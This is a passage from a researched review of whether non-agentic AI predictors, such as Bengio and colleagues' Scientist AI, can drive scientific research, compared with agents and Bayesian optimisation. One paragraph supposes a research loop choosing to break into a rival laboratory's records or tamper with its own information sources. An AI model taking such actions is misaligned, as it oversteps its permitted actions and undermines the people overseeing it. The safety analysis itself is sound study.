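The ranking changes as results come in. If the catalyst survives experiment 1, the theories have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and repeating the experiment would yield only 0.21 bits of information on average. The cycle is therefore a closed loop in which something has to recalculate the values after each result.

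A short program could do this for two experiments, but a laboratory may have too many possible experiments to list. Choosing 5 ingredients out of 100, each at one of 10 concentrations, gives more than seven trillion mixtures. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train an experiment generator. It would be another GFlowNet, and the more informative an experiment is expected to be, the more often the generator would propose it.

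Scoring even one experiment is slow when there are many theories and possible results, so the proposal is to first train another network to estimate the information gain. A program generates the training data from imaginary experiments. It picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the posterior, and draws a result from that theory's predictions. It then divides the result's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. In experiment 1, if the program draws the sulphur theory and the catalyst survives, the number is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85. If the catalyst fails, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Under the sulphur theory the catalyst survives nine times in ten, so the numbers average 0.53, the same as before. The heat theory gives the same average. A network that learns to predict these numbers can score new experiments immediately.

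Information gain leaves out some things that scientists care about, such as cost and preparation. If experiment 1 cost more than 28 times as much as experiment 2, checking for discolouration would provide more information for the money. Building a better microscope provides no information about sulphur by itself, but it might make ten good experiments possible. A laboratory that ranked experiments one at a time would never build it. The laboratory could instead score whole sequences of experiments, which is a form of planning, but ordinary code could do this planning and the score could still measure information.

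### Moving agency into the scaffold

In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a more formal version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of it concerns the part that answers questions, now called the Predictor. Its training data separate what people claimed from what is known to be true. If a journal article reports that a compound lowers blood pressure, the data record only that the article makes this claim, and the Predictor must estimate whether it is true. This seems useful for research, where published findings often conflict. A companion network called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, much as a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a theorem.

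The new version also has a stricter training rule, which forbids anything in training that favours a Predictor because of the real or predicted effects of its answers. The experiment generator from 2025 learns to propose experiments for their predicted effect on what people know, so making it part of the Predictor would break this rule. It would have to be a separate component.

Bengio and colleagues put "any required agency (e.g., for creative thought)" into scaffold code that people can audit and that the Predictor can block. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives searching and using tools as other examples of such agency. The change answers an objection much like Branwen's, that a non-agentic AI would lose because a competitive AI has to run experiments, look for information and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or explicit code can do the acting,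 so the Predictor, the component that has to stay honest, only has to estimate.

Whether the original claim still holds depends on how much of the thinking happens in the scaffold. Suppose the scaffold is a short program that gets probabilities from the Predictor, calculates the information gain of each permitted experiment and picks the experiment with the highest gain. The claim then holds, because no part of the system has learned to pursue goals by acting in the world. But the 2026 paper also allows a scaffold to consult an untrusted agent and use the Predictor only to check its suggestions. A laboratory could therefore build a research system in which a reward-trained agent produces all the ideas. That system might be safer than the agent alone, but it would be evidence that research does need agents.

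In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that generating hypotheses and designing good experiments didn't require human-like agency. Their example of creative thought is a partial concession, since they now allow that some creative work may require some kind of agency. They don't describe the code that would supply it. An auditor can read a rule for ranking experiments in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to write a rule for having good ideas. The creative part may therefore have to be another trained network, which is much harder to audit.

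The paper sets limits on such a network. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, it should be scored only on how accurate it makes the Predictor, not on its effects on the world. Using a tool is acceptable only if it reduces the error in the Predictor's answer to the current question. This rule suits calculations and simulations well but laboratory experiments less so, because an experiment supplies new facts that even a perfect calculation from the old data would have missed. The paper does not cover how to design a Scientist AI that uses tools or acts fully as an agent, so the newer framework still has no detailed counterpart to the research cycle of 2025.

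The argument for the Predictor's accuracy also assumes that its data will eventually reveal as much about the causes of events as observation ever could. Someone has to collect those data, and as the example of A and B showed, passive records can leave the direction of causation undetermined however many there are. Choosing which data to collect is no easier when the scaffold does it.

### A reward inside the generator

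A sceptic could say that the experiment generator is really reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues define a GFlowNet as a network that samples in proportion to a "reward function", and the generator's reward is information.

Bengio and colleagues have two replies. First, the generator's score comes from imaginary experiments inside the computer, so it can't raise the score by changing anything in the world. YouTube's recommender, by contrast, learned from what its users did. Second, the generator learns to produce proposals with probability proportional to their scores, rather than looking only for the highest. This reply is weaker, because if one proposal scores a thousand times more than all the others combined, the generator will produce it almost every time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with plans of action, where sampling the most probable plans might come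 to resemble maximising a reward.

The generator probably doesn't meet the first condition for being non-agentic, because its training favours actions for their predicted effects, even if the only effect that counts is how much people learn. It meets the second condition when people make the decisions, because it makes a proposal and stops.

Training on imaginary experiments also has a drawback. An agent that learns from real experiments finds out when its expectations were wrong, but the generator learns from the system's own theories. If those theories are overconfident, it will propose experiments that are informative only according to a mistaken model. The real results should then correct the theories in the next cycle, but only after the laboratory has paid for the experiment. Bengio and colleagues hope to limit such mistakes by having the theory generator keep every plausible theory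 under consideration.

### Posteriors that nobody can compute

A system cannot weigh every plausible theory exactly, because to calculate a posterior probability it would have to add up all the ways the evidence could have come about. If the question leaves out 30 relevant yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior instead. They can generate as much training data as they like from the system's own theories, so they expect accuracy to keep improving with more computing power. In theory, a perfectly trained network would give the exact posterior, but this is little help in predicting how accurate a network would be on any budget a laboratory could afford.

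The most serious error would be to miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where the climber knows the height of each spot visited and has to guess the rest. Suppose moisture in the gas destroys the catalyst, but the theory generator never produces that theory. In experiment 1 the catalyst fails even without sulphur. The calculation then gives heat a probability of 90%, although heat has nothing to do with the failure, so the chemists spend the next month on cooling.

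One remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. The system would then overlook nothing already in the literature, which could be very valuable to a chemist who has read only a small part of it. This remedy helps less with discoveries that need a new theory.

Approximation can also favour the wrong theories. To judge a theory, the system has to calculate its predictions, which takes too much computing for some correct theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of quantum physics, which in principle covers large molecules but is impractical to compute for them. With limited computing, the system would give more weight to chemical rules of thumb in such cases. Human scientists do the same and usually benefit. But the system could also rate a new, correct theory below a familiar one only because the new one is hard to calculate with.

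Agents can't compute exact posteriors either, so none of this shows that they would do better. But they may be able to get around the problem by trial and error. A chemist who wants a durable catalyst can test many and keep the best without learning why the others failed, and an agent can do the same. So the difficulty of computing posteriors probably puts non-agentic AI at less of a disadvantage when the aim is to explain something than when the aim is to make something work. The 2026 version of the proposal deals with large errors partly by having the system decline to answer. That is sensible when a wrong answer could be dangerous, but a research assistant that often declines isn't much help.

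### People as the slow step

People carry out the experiments in the proposed cycle, so Branwen's point about Amdahl's law applies. As with the drug trial, approval time hardly matters when the experiment takes weeks. But if the experiment is a one-minute simulation and a chemist takes ten minutes to review it, automatic approval would make the cycle eleven times faster.

Laboratories can reduce the delay by approving experiments in batches, and a generator that makes varied proposals is well suited to this. But batches waste some experiments, because researchers can't use one result to choose the next experiment in the same batch. The engineer who needed ten tests, one after another, to find the alloy's cut-off to within 0.001 could instead run three evenly spaced tests at a time. Each batch would cut the remaining interval to a quarter, so five batches would give the same precision. She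 would need only five approvals but would have to run 15 tests.

Bengio and colleagues don't rule out automating the work. They think a narrow agent might safely operate a drug-discovery robot if it can act only through that equipment and knows little outside its field. The agent would carry out the steps, while the predictor and the generator would still choose the experiments. They also suggest that predictors specialised in one field, such as those that predict protein structures, may be enough for much of science. If so, the model, the robot and the list of permitted experiments could all stay fairly small.

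### When the loop becomes an agent

Scientist AI is meant to treat each query as new, with no memory of earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would become an agent if someone kept feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query, because it could then update its knowledge from one step to the next. They want to avoid this, at least when the system is supposed to be non-agentic.

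Like an agent's loop, the research cycle feeds new observations back to the AI. The two differ mainly in what the person or program running the loop asks for. In the research cycle, they ask which experiment would best separate the theories. They could turn the system into an agent by asking what someone with a certain goal would do next and carrying out the answer. The code for the two loops could be almost identical, so the design's safety depends heavily on who controls the loop. Bengio and colleagues call for laws and security measures as well as technical safeguards.

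This supports their side on the question of capability. If a few lines of code can turn a predictor into a competent agent, then most of the competence was already in the predictor, and training it to pursue goals added little. If a reward-trained agent built with the same resources did much better, that would support Branwen.

Even the research loop could cause trouble if it can choose from a wide enough range of actions. For example, breaking into a rival laboratory's records might yield more information than any legitimate experiment. Bengio and colleagues also worry about a system that tampers with the sources of its information, and they would exclude such actions from the experiments it may consider. Excluding them is easy when the system chooses from a list of mixtures, but a system that can propose anything it can describe in words would have to rely on the predictor's estimates of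 harm.

### No measured results yet

As of December 2026, LawZero has published no measurements of how well Scientist AI does research or any other task. The 2026 paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. It argues that the Predictor can in principle match a language model's ability to predict text and leaves the testing to later work. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA and said they would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

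There is some evidence about parts of the proposal. Earlier researchers used GFlowNets to generate causal models of data and to sample them roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But according to Bengio and colleagues, those causal models were short and limited to one field, and the networks were much smaller than the leading AI systems. Nobody has shown that the method works for causal models as complicated as the theories in a typical biology paper.

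LawZero may also build other tools before one for scientific research. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't settled on its eventual product. Its immediate goal was a tool that attaches to other companies' AI models and blocks harmful behaviour.

A fair comparison with an agent would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues don't want to build the final Predictor from an existing language model, because such models learn to imitate people and may pick up human goals. LawZero would therefore have to train a large model from scratch, while a company building a research agent can start from the best model it already has. As a cheaper test, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on the new kind of data with the new objective, then checking whether it reasons more accurately.

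## Predicting protein structures and experimental results

LawZero hasn't yet tested its general predictor on research, but biologists have relied on a specialised one for years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of AI advancing science without an agent. AlphaFold had a fixed question and plenty of data. Most experiments have neither, and language models have been much less reliable at predicting their results.

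### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and gives confidence scores for its predictions. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that this takes minutes or hours and gives researchers a starting point that might otherwise have taken months or years of experiments.

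DeepMind trained AlphaFold on amino acid sequences and on structures that laboratories had measured. The sequences help because the same protein varies slightly between species, and positions that usually change together probably touch in the folded protein. During training, a program compares each predicted structure with the measured one and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. AlphaFold learned only to match measurements and does nothing except answer queries, so it meets both conditions for being non-agentic.

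Every two years the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) asks entrants to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 dominated the 14th round in 2020, and CASP's co-founder John Moult said it had "largely solved" the problem. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Anyone can now look up more than 260 million predictions in Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that by the 16th round, in 2024, at least one entrant predicted the correct overall fold of each domain, a part of a protein that folds on its own.

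Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose protein structure prediction because its success or failure would be clear. The task is the same for every protein, and a laboratory measurement shows whether a prediction is right. Because the task is fixed and there are decades of measurements to learn from, a system only has to predict structures, and there are no further decisions for an agent to make.

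Biologists chose which proteins to measure in the course of their own projects. Predictors depend on the resulting data, so they may struggle where it is scarce. There are fewer measured structures of proteins bound to small molecules, such as drugs, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) lists the expected growth in such data as one of two promising trends. Someone will have to decide which experiments to run to produce that data.

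### Newer predictors

Much of the competition since 2024 has been over predicting how proteins bind to each other and to drugs, and one hard case is how an antibody binds to its target. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* compares three open models with AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024. The table gives the share of predictions that came close enough to the measured structure by DockQ, a standard score for predictions of how two molecules fit together. The stricter test uses a September 2021 cut-off to keep its structures out of the training data.

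| Predictor | FoldBench | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | Not given | 68.2% |

The FoldBench column probably exaggerates the progress. Tamarind Bio hosts these models for customers, and it took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running AlphaFold 3 alongside the other models. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 scored only 50% on the same kind of complex, against 47% for AlphaFold 3, although ESMFold2 did not use the related sequences that AlphaFold 3 uses. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports that the two performed similarly on FoldBench as a whole when both had those sequences. The stricter test's lead of about 4 to 7 points for the best models seems more believable than the column's lead of 28.

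Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested predictors on a more practical question, whether a designed protein would bind to its target in the laboratory. Of 3,532 earlier designs, 391 had done so. Each predictor ranked the designs for a target, and the ranking was scored by average precision. For each design that binds, this measure takes the share of binders among the designs ranked up to and including that one, then averages those shares. If the binders in a list of four are at ranks 1 and 3, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A random order would score about 0.11, the overall share of binders. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, a fast version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62, and three newer predictors together scored 0.66.

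In drug discovery, the leading system may be IsoDDE from Isomorphic Labs, the company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold. In the company's own tests, IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on difficult pairs of proteins and small molecules. It also predicted the strength of their binding more accurately than the best physics-based simulations, in much less time and for much less money.

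CASP counted 269 registered groups in its 17th round, in 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several predictors in parallel, estimates the quality of each candidate structure and keeps the best. These steps form a fixed scaffold, and none of them, as described, requires a model with goals.

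### What AlphaFold left to people

Researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, but a biologist working on the vaccine has to decide which of the parasite's proteins to target, whether the predicted shape is good enough for the purpose, and what to make and test. Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and Randolph reports that researchers still struggle to predict those changes.

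It is easier to decide whether to trust a prediction when its confidence score has a definite meaning. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) converted AlphaFold's scores for how proteins fit together into probabilities that the prediction passes a DockQ threshold. For example, if 120 of 200 past predictions that scored about 0.7 passed the threshold, a new prediction with that score gets a probability of 60%. The method, isotonic calibration, only assumes that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. This simple correction works because AlphaFold's scores already tend to be higher for better predictions.

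### Predicting how an experiment will come out

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave language models a far more varied set of questions. Experts wrote 405 questions across 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, using studies that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models' training data. The models read a description of each experiment and what the researchers measured, then predicted the result. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice; 28% require a number, which had to fall within a range the experts considered acceptable; and the rest require a written prediction, which another language model marked against the experts' criteria. The models couldn't search the web, where they might have found the papers.

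The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the answers right. Gemini 3 Pro leads the ranking on Scale AI's *SciPredict* page with 25%. Human specialists, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20%. These scores are all low. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, assuming each of those questions has three or four options and one right answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

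The specialists and the models rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists' ratings were a much better guide to their own accuracy. They were right about 5% of the time when they chose 1, and about 80% of the time when they chose 5. A laboratory could reasonably act on the predictions rated 5, though the specialists can't have given that rating to more than about a quarter of the questions, or their overall score would have been above 20%. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. They did better on the questions that the specialists had rated as feasible, so a person could sort a model's predictions by how trustworthy they were, though this would take time.

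This failing would matter a lot in a research cycle like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, because expected information gain depends on the predicted probabilities. In the catalyst example, suppose the predictor gives the catalyst a 0.9 probability of surviving if sulphur is the problem and 0.1 if heat is, but the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4. The chemists would expect the experiment to yield 0.53 bits of information, when the correct figure is 0.03. If the catalyst survived, they would be 90% sure of the sulphur theory when they should be only 60% sure.

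The correction that Elofsson and colleagues applied to AlphaFold wouldn't help here. If 20% of a model's predictions are right at every level of confidence, the corrected probability is always 20%. That would be accurate on average, but a laboratory couldn't use it to choose between predictions.

BrainBench, an earlier neuroscience test published by Luo and colleagues in 2024, gave a much more favourable result. Models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. They were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists, and were right more often when they were more confident. The task was easier than SciPredict's, since the correct result was always shown and guessing would score 50%. BrainBench also measured confidence differently, using the gap between the probabilities a model gave to the two texts, while SciPredict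 asked models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities may be a better guide to its reliability than its self-ratings, which would favour a design like LawZero's that returns probabilities directly.

SciPredict also found that the models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when experts supplied relevant background facts. Most models did worse when they wrote their own background notes first, often because the notes were misleading or irrelevant. Giving a model facts it already knew usually helped, so part of the difficulty was picking out the relevant facts.

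### Agents that call predictors

A language model that is bad at predicting experiments can call a program that is better at it. Corin Wagen, who works on simulation software for chemistry, argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that scientific agents will use such tools indefinitely. To simulate a protein with a drug attached, for example, an agent has to decide where to add missing hydrogen atoms, which approximation of the forces to use and how long to run the simulation. Wagen thinks current models can often work this out, but a ready-made tool saves them from doing it every time. Tools also help check a model's reasoning about three-dimensional shapes, which is hard to do in text, and they leave a record of the agent's work that scientists can follow.

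Wagen acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter. His best argument is probably that a small program that predicts one chemical property would be cheaper than a large language model even if the two were equally accurate. He compares such a program to a calculator, which people use even for sums they could do in their heads. A company can also retrain the program every week on new data.

A few studies have compared agents with and without their tools. In *PHMForge* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance tasks such as predicting when a machine will fail, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks with specialised tools and 25% when it had to write its own code instead. The test was meant to measure how well agents use those tools, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary work. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 language models 75 chemistry tools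 and 1,078 tasks, including predicting the yield of a reaction. Stronger models gained more from the tools, but the best scored only 0.545 out of 1. The agents often submitted chemically invalid results although their tools had run without errors. For example, a quantum calculation can return a plausible energy for a molecule in the wrong spin state.

Predictors can also make an agent perform worse. In *MADE* (2026), an agent searching for stable materials did better without a tool that used machine learning to score candidates, perhaps because the scores led it towards the wrong ones.

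The distinction between language models and specialised predictors may disappear. Tetra-1, from the Chinese start-up SimpleX, is a language model that builds protein structures in the middle of its reasoning, checks them and revises them. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) reports that Tetra-1 succeeded on 53.1% of cases in the company's own test on proteins and small molecules unlike those in earlier data. That was about twice the rate of both AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for scientific work. So on this test a general agent did roughly as well as a predictor from 2024, and a more specialised model beat both.

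Tetra-1 also accepts written questions. SimpleX gave it the sequence of PTP1B, a protein involved in diabetes, and a sentence about a hidden pocket that opens when an inhibitor binds. After four rounds of reasoning, it produced a structure with the pocket open, whereas AlphaFold 3 tends to return the more common closed shape. Scientists had already found this pocket, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it. Tetra-1 works as an oracle for its user, answering the questions it is given, but internally it runs a loop that selects what to revise.

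Anthropic's binder study, which Shanehsazzadeh describes, tested agents and predictors together on a complete design problem. Two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets, as many drugs and diagnostic tests must. The agents researched each target, chose where on its surface the protein should attach, ran open-source design programs, scored the candidates with structure predictors and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and the rate among top-ranked designs was 49%. Adaptyv, one of the laboratories, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at operating these tools.

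It is harder to tell how much of this needed an agent. The average precision of Claude's rankings was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the predictors' score alone and about a third for a random order. Claude had based its rankings mostly on that score, and its own judgement made no measurable improvement. For TNFα, a difficult target, one campaign delivered 30 designs, and 2 of them bound. A fixed rule based on the predictors' scores then picked 30 more from the candidates Claude had passed over, and 2 of those also bound. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a rule could have selected the designs.

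A rule could often have chosen where the designs should attach, too, because on eight of the ten targets where a natural partner's binding site was known, at least 91% of the designs aimed for that site. The clearest exception was RBX1, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, where only 14% did. Of Claude's 90 designs for RBX1, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. In a side-by-side laboratory test, Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner. Choosing an unusual site may have helped, but the agents had also been able to read the competition's results.

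Shanehsazzadeh's study shows a saving in labour. People chose the targets, wrote a 16,000-word prompt and ordered the tests, and in one or two days the agents did software work that would otherwise have taken experts days. Much of the expertise came from the prompt, which required seven particular design methods and specified which score Claude should rank by. The study doesn't measure a capability gap, because it didn't test human experts or a fixed pipeline with the same tools and budget.

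None of the 90 designs for one target, a bacterial protein called MBP, bound to it. The predictors had scored them almost as highly as the designs for successful targets, so neither Claude nor a fixed rule based on those scores could easily have predicted the failure. It showed up only in the laboratory tests, after the agents had finished and could no longer try something else.

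## Choosing the next experiment

Laboratories usually get results back while they still have money for more tests, so they have to decide what to try next. Branwen would expect agents to be especially good at this, but chemists already had a fairly simple statistical method for it, Bayesian optimisation. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared it with language models on the same problems.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

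Active learning picks experiments for what they teach. Bayesian optimisation usually looks for the best result, such as the recipe with the highest yield, so it has to balance learning more against using what it already knows. It repeats four steps:

1. A program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For each untested recipe, the model gives a predicted yield and an uncertainty, which is larger for recipes unlike any tested before.
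2. An acquisition rule turns those two numbers into a score.
3. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score.
4. The program adds the result to the data and starts again, until the budget runs out.

A common acquisition rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a test should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give the formula:

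EI = (μ − *f*\*) × Φ(*Z*) + σ × φ(*Z*), where *Z* = (μ − *f*\*) / σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is the uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and *f*\* is the best yield so far. Φ(*Z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *Z*, and φ(*Z*) is the height of the bell curve at *Z*. Another rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted yield. Akke and colleagues use a multiple of two.

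Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70% and three recipes remain.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 2 | 1.40 | 75 |
| B | 65% | 10 | 1.98 | 85 |
| C | 50% | 12 | 0.24 | 74 |

For recipe B, *Z* is −0.5, so the expected improvement is −5 × 0.309 + 10 × 0.352 = 1.98 percentage points. A program that always tested the recipe with the highest prediction would choose A, but both rules choose B because B has a fair chance of being much better than 70%.

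The next choice depends on B's yield. Suppose B and C share an ingredient, so that their yields have a correlation of 0.5, while A's yield is unrelated to either. If B yields only 58%, the model lowers its prediction for C to 46%, and A is the obvious next test. If B yields 80%, the model raises its prediction for C to 59%. C is then a better choice than A, which has almost no chance of beating B, but C's expected improvement is only 0.08 points, so the chemist might reasonably stop.

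This is a closed loop. Unlike the halving rule, it favours high yields, but that preference comes from a formula the chemist chose. The underlying model only makes predictions, and these would be the same from the same data if the chemist wanted the lowest yield. The program has no aim beyond the formula's score, and it scores only the listed recipes.

### Robots that mix and measure

A self-driving laboratory connects such a loop to robots. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier examples, including a mobile robot that mixed photocatalysts and a system that optimised thin films. Another, A-Lab, makes inorganic materials. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), A-Lab chose its experiments using active learning, computed predictions and knowledge from the literature.

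Qin and colleagues tested Bayesian optimisation against an agent running on Claude Opus 5. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, then measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The aim was to match a target mixture to within the instrument's error. Each run lasted about four hours and produced 48 mixtures unattended. The agent was told only that it had to choose some numbers called *x* to produce others called *y*, and it could write and run Python code before each choice.

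Bayesian optimisation matched the first target after 21 mixtures and the second after 34, but never matched the third. The agent matched them after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Each method had only one run per target, so luck may explain some of the difference, but the starting procedure probably explains more. The Bayesian optimiser's first 12 mixtures were random, and the agent matched two of the targets in fewer than 12. The agent started with equal parts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone. An engineer could give a Bayesian optimiser the same five starting mixtures.

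After that, the agent fitted several kinds of curve to the data and checked whether the measurements were drifting. This flexibility is harder to replace with a fixed rule, because someone would have to anticipate which curves and checks might help. But the agent also kept trying, without success, to improve on the third target after concluding that only measurement noise remained.

Mistakes also do more harm when experiments use physical equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command from a language model can damage instruments or waste scarce materials, whereas a Bayesian optimiser that picks from a list of safe recipes can only waste a test.

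### Language models on recorded experiments

Most comparisons use published experiments instead of new laboratory work. Researchers take a set that covers nearly every combination of ingredients, hide the results, and reveal each one when a method selects that experiment.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of chemical reactions. Each method had 20 rounds to find the best conditions, and the researchers repeated every search 20 times. In each round, the language models saw all earlier results. The strongest matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective, and the advantage was largest where good conditions were rare. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth, where the chemist wanted more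 of one product and less of another. Some language models also repeated conditions they had already tried, which a short piece of code could prevent.

Akke and colleagues got less favourable results for language models. They tested five models on seven datasets, including proteins, catalysts and materials for solar cells, with 30 to 100 experiments per campaign. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no language-model setup clearly beat even the average statistical method across all seven.

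The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Akke and colleagues mostly used statistical models that earlier researchers had developed for those particular datasets, while MacKnight and colleagues used a general-purpose package. A laboratory working on a new reaction wouldn't have a model already tuned to it, so MacKnight and colleagues' comparison may be closer to ordinary use. Performance also depends on the type of problem. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) found language models strong at improving molecules but brittle on purely mathematical functions, where knowledge of chemistry doesn't help.

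Akke and colleagues also compared the same language models in different roles. In one, the model reasoned and proposed the next batch of experiments. In another, which they call an agent, it could also run the statistical method as a tool and choose the acquisition rule. This extra freedom didn't reliably improve the scores. In both roles a script supplied the results of each batch, so the study compares two ways of choosing experiments rather than a system with goals and one without.

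### Whether the models used the results

A language model could do well in these tests without learning anything from the experiments, because its training data may already contain information about which genes or ingredients tend to work.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave models false feedback to test whether they learn from experimental results. The task was to find genes that affect a cell in a certain way when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then saw the results. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results so they no longer matched the right genes. This made no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found an average of 53 relevant genes over five datasets with the true results and 54 with the shuffled ones. Classical methods also beat the smaller open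 models on most of the datasets.

Those models are now old, and later studies suggest that newer ones do respond to results. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) changed the scores shown to a language model while it tuned another neural network, and the model's proposals changed too. With 20 trials, the model also beat random search and a classical optimiser.

A model can respond to results without using them well. Akke and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and from its choices, then measured how far the beliefs moved after each batch. If a rational reasoner could predict which way the next result would move its beliefs, it would already have moved them. The models' beliefs changed in predictable ways, in a pattern that indicates overreaction to new data. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' written reasoning, yet they kept proposing candidates close to those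 already tested. When the researchers removed the list of past results and left only the statistical tool, the choices became more exploratory, but the scores didn't reliably improve.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a different field. The study compared nine methods for tuning the training of a small language model, running each method three times with 24 hours of computing per run. Some settings crash the training because they use too much memory. One language-model method could see every earlier crash, but 48% of the settings it proposed crashed, not much better than the 56% for random choice. The rate was 11% for TPE, a classical method that models which settings have done well and badly.

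The final scores measure how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The starting score was about 0.991.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model choosing 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model rewriting the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 |

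The language model did much better when it could rewrite the training code, which gave it options that weren't on the list, but it still only matched TPE. The hybrid did best. In it, a classical optimiser ran the search, and the language model could replace its proposal in 30% of the trials. When Ferreira and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, worse than random choice. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an agent sets up and runs established Bayesian optimisers, and the benchmarks also give some support to combining language models with classical optimisers.

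Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, used a language model and then a small neural network to choose which genes to test in gene-editing screens. They collected 1,389 past screens and trained the network on 1,349 of them. In a new screen, the language model chooses the genes for the first three of ten rounds, when there are few results to learn from, and the network chooses them for the rest. On 20 later screens, the combination found 27.7% of the relevant genes after testing about 5% of the candidates, more than either language models or the network found alone. In one screen, the network's choices for the fourth round included 11 relevant genes when it was given the earlier results and 7 when it wasn't.

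The researchers first trained this network to predict which genes would be relevant. But they then used reinforcement learning on simulated campaigns, rewarding it for finding more relevant genes than it would have found without feedback. So it isn't a pure predictor, because it learned to choose experiments partly by practising on old ones, as Branwen would expect. Its reward came from recorded results, and the only action it could take was to rank genes.

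### TasteVal

All these methods choose from a list or adjust something that already exists, but researchers often have to think of the experiment first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data for a language model or modelling human preferences.

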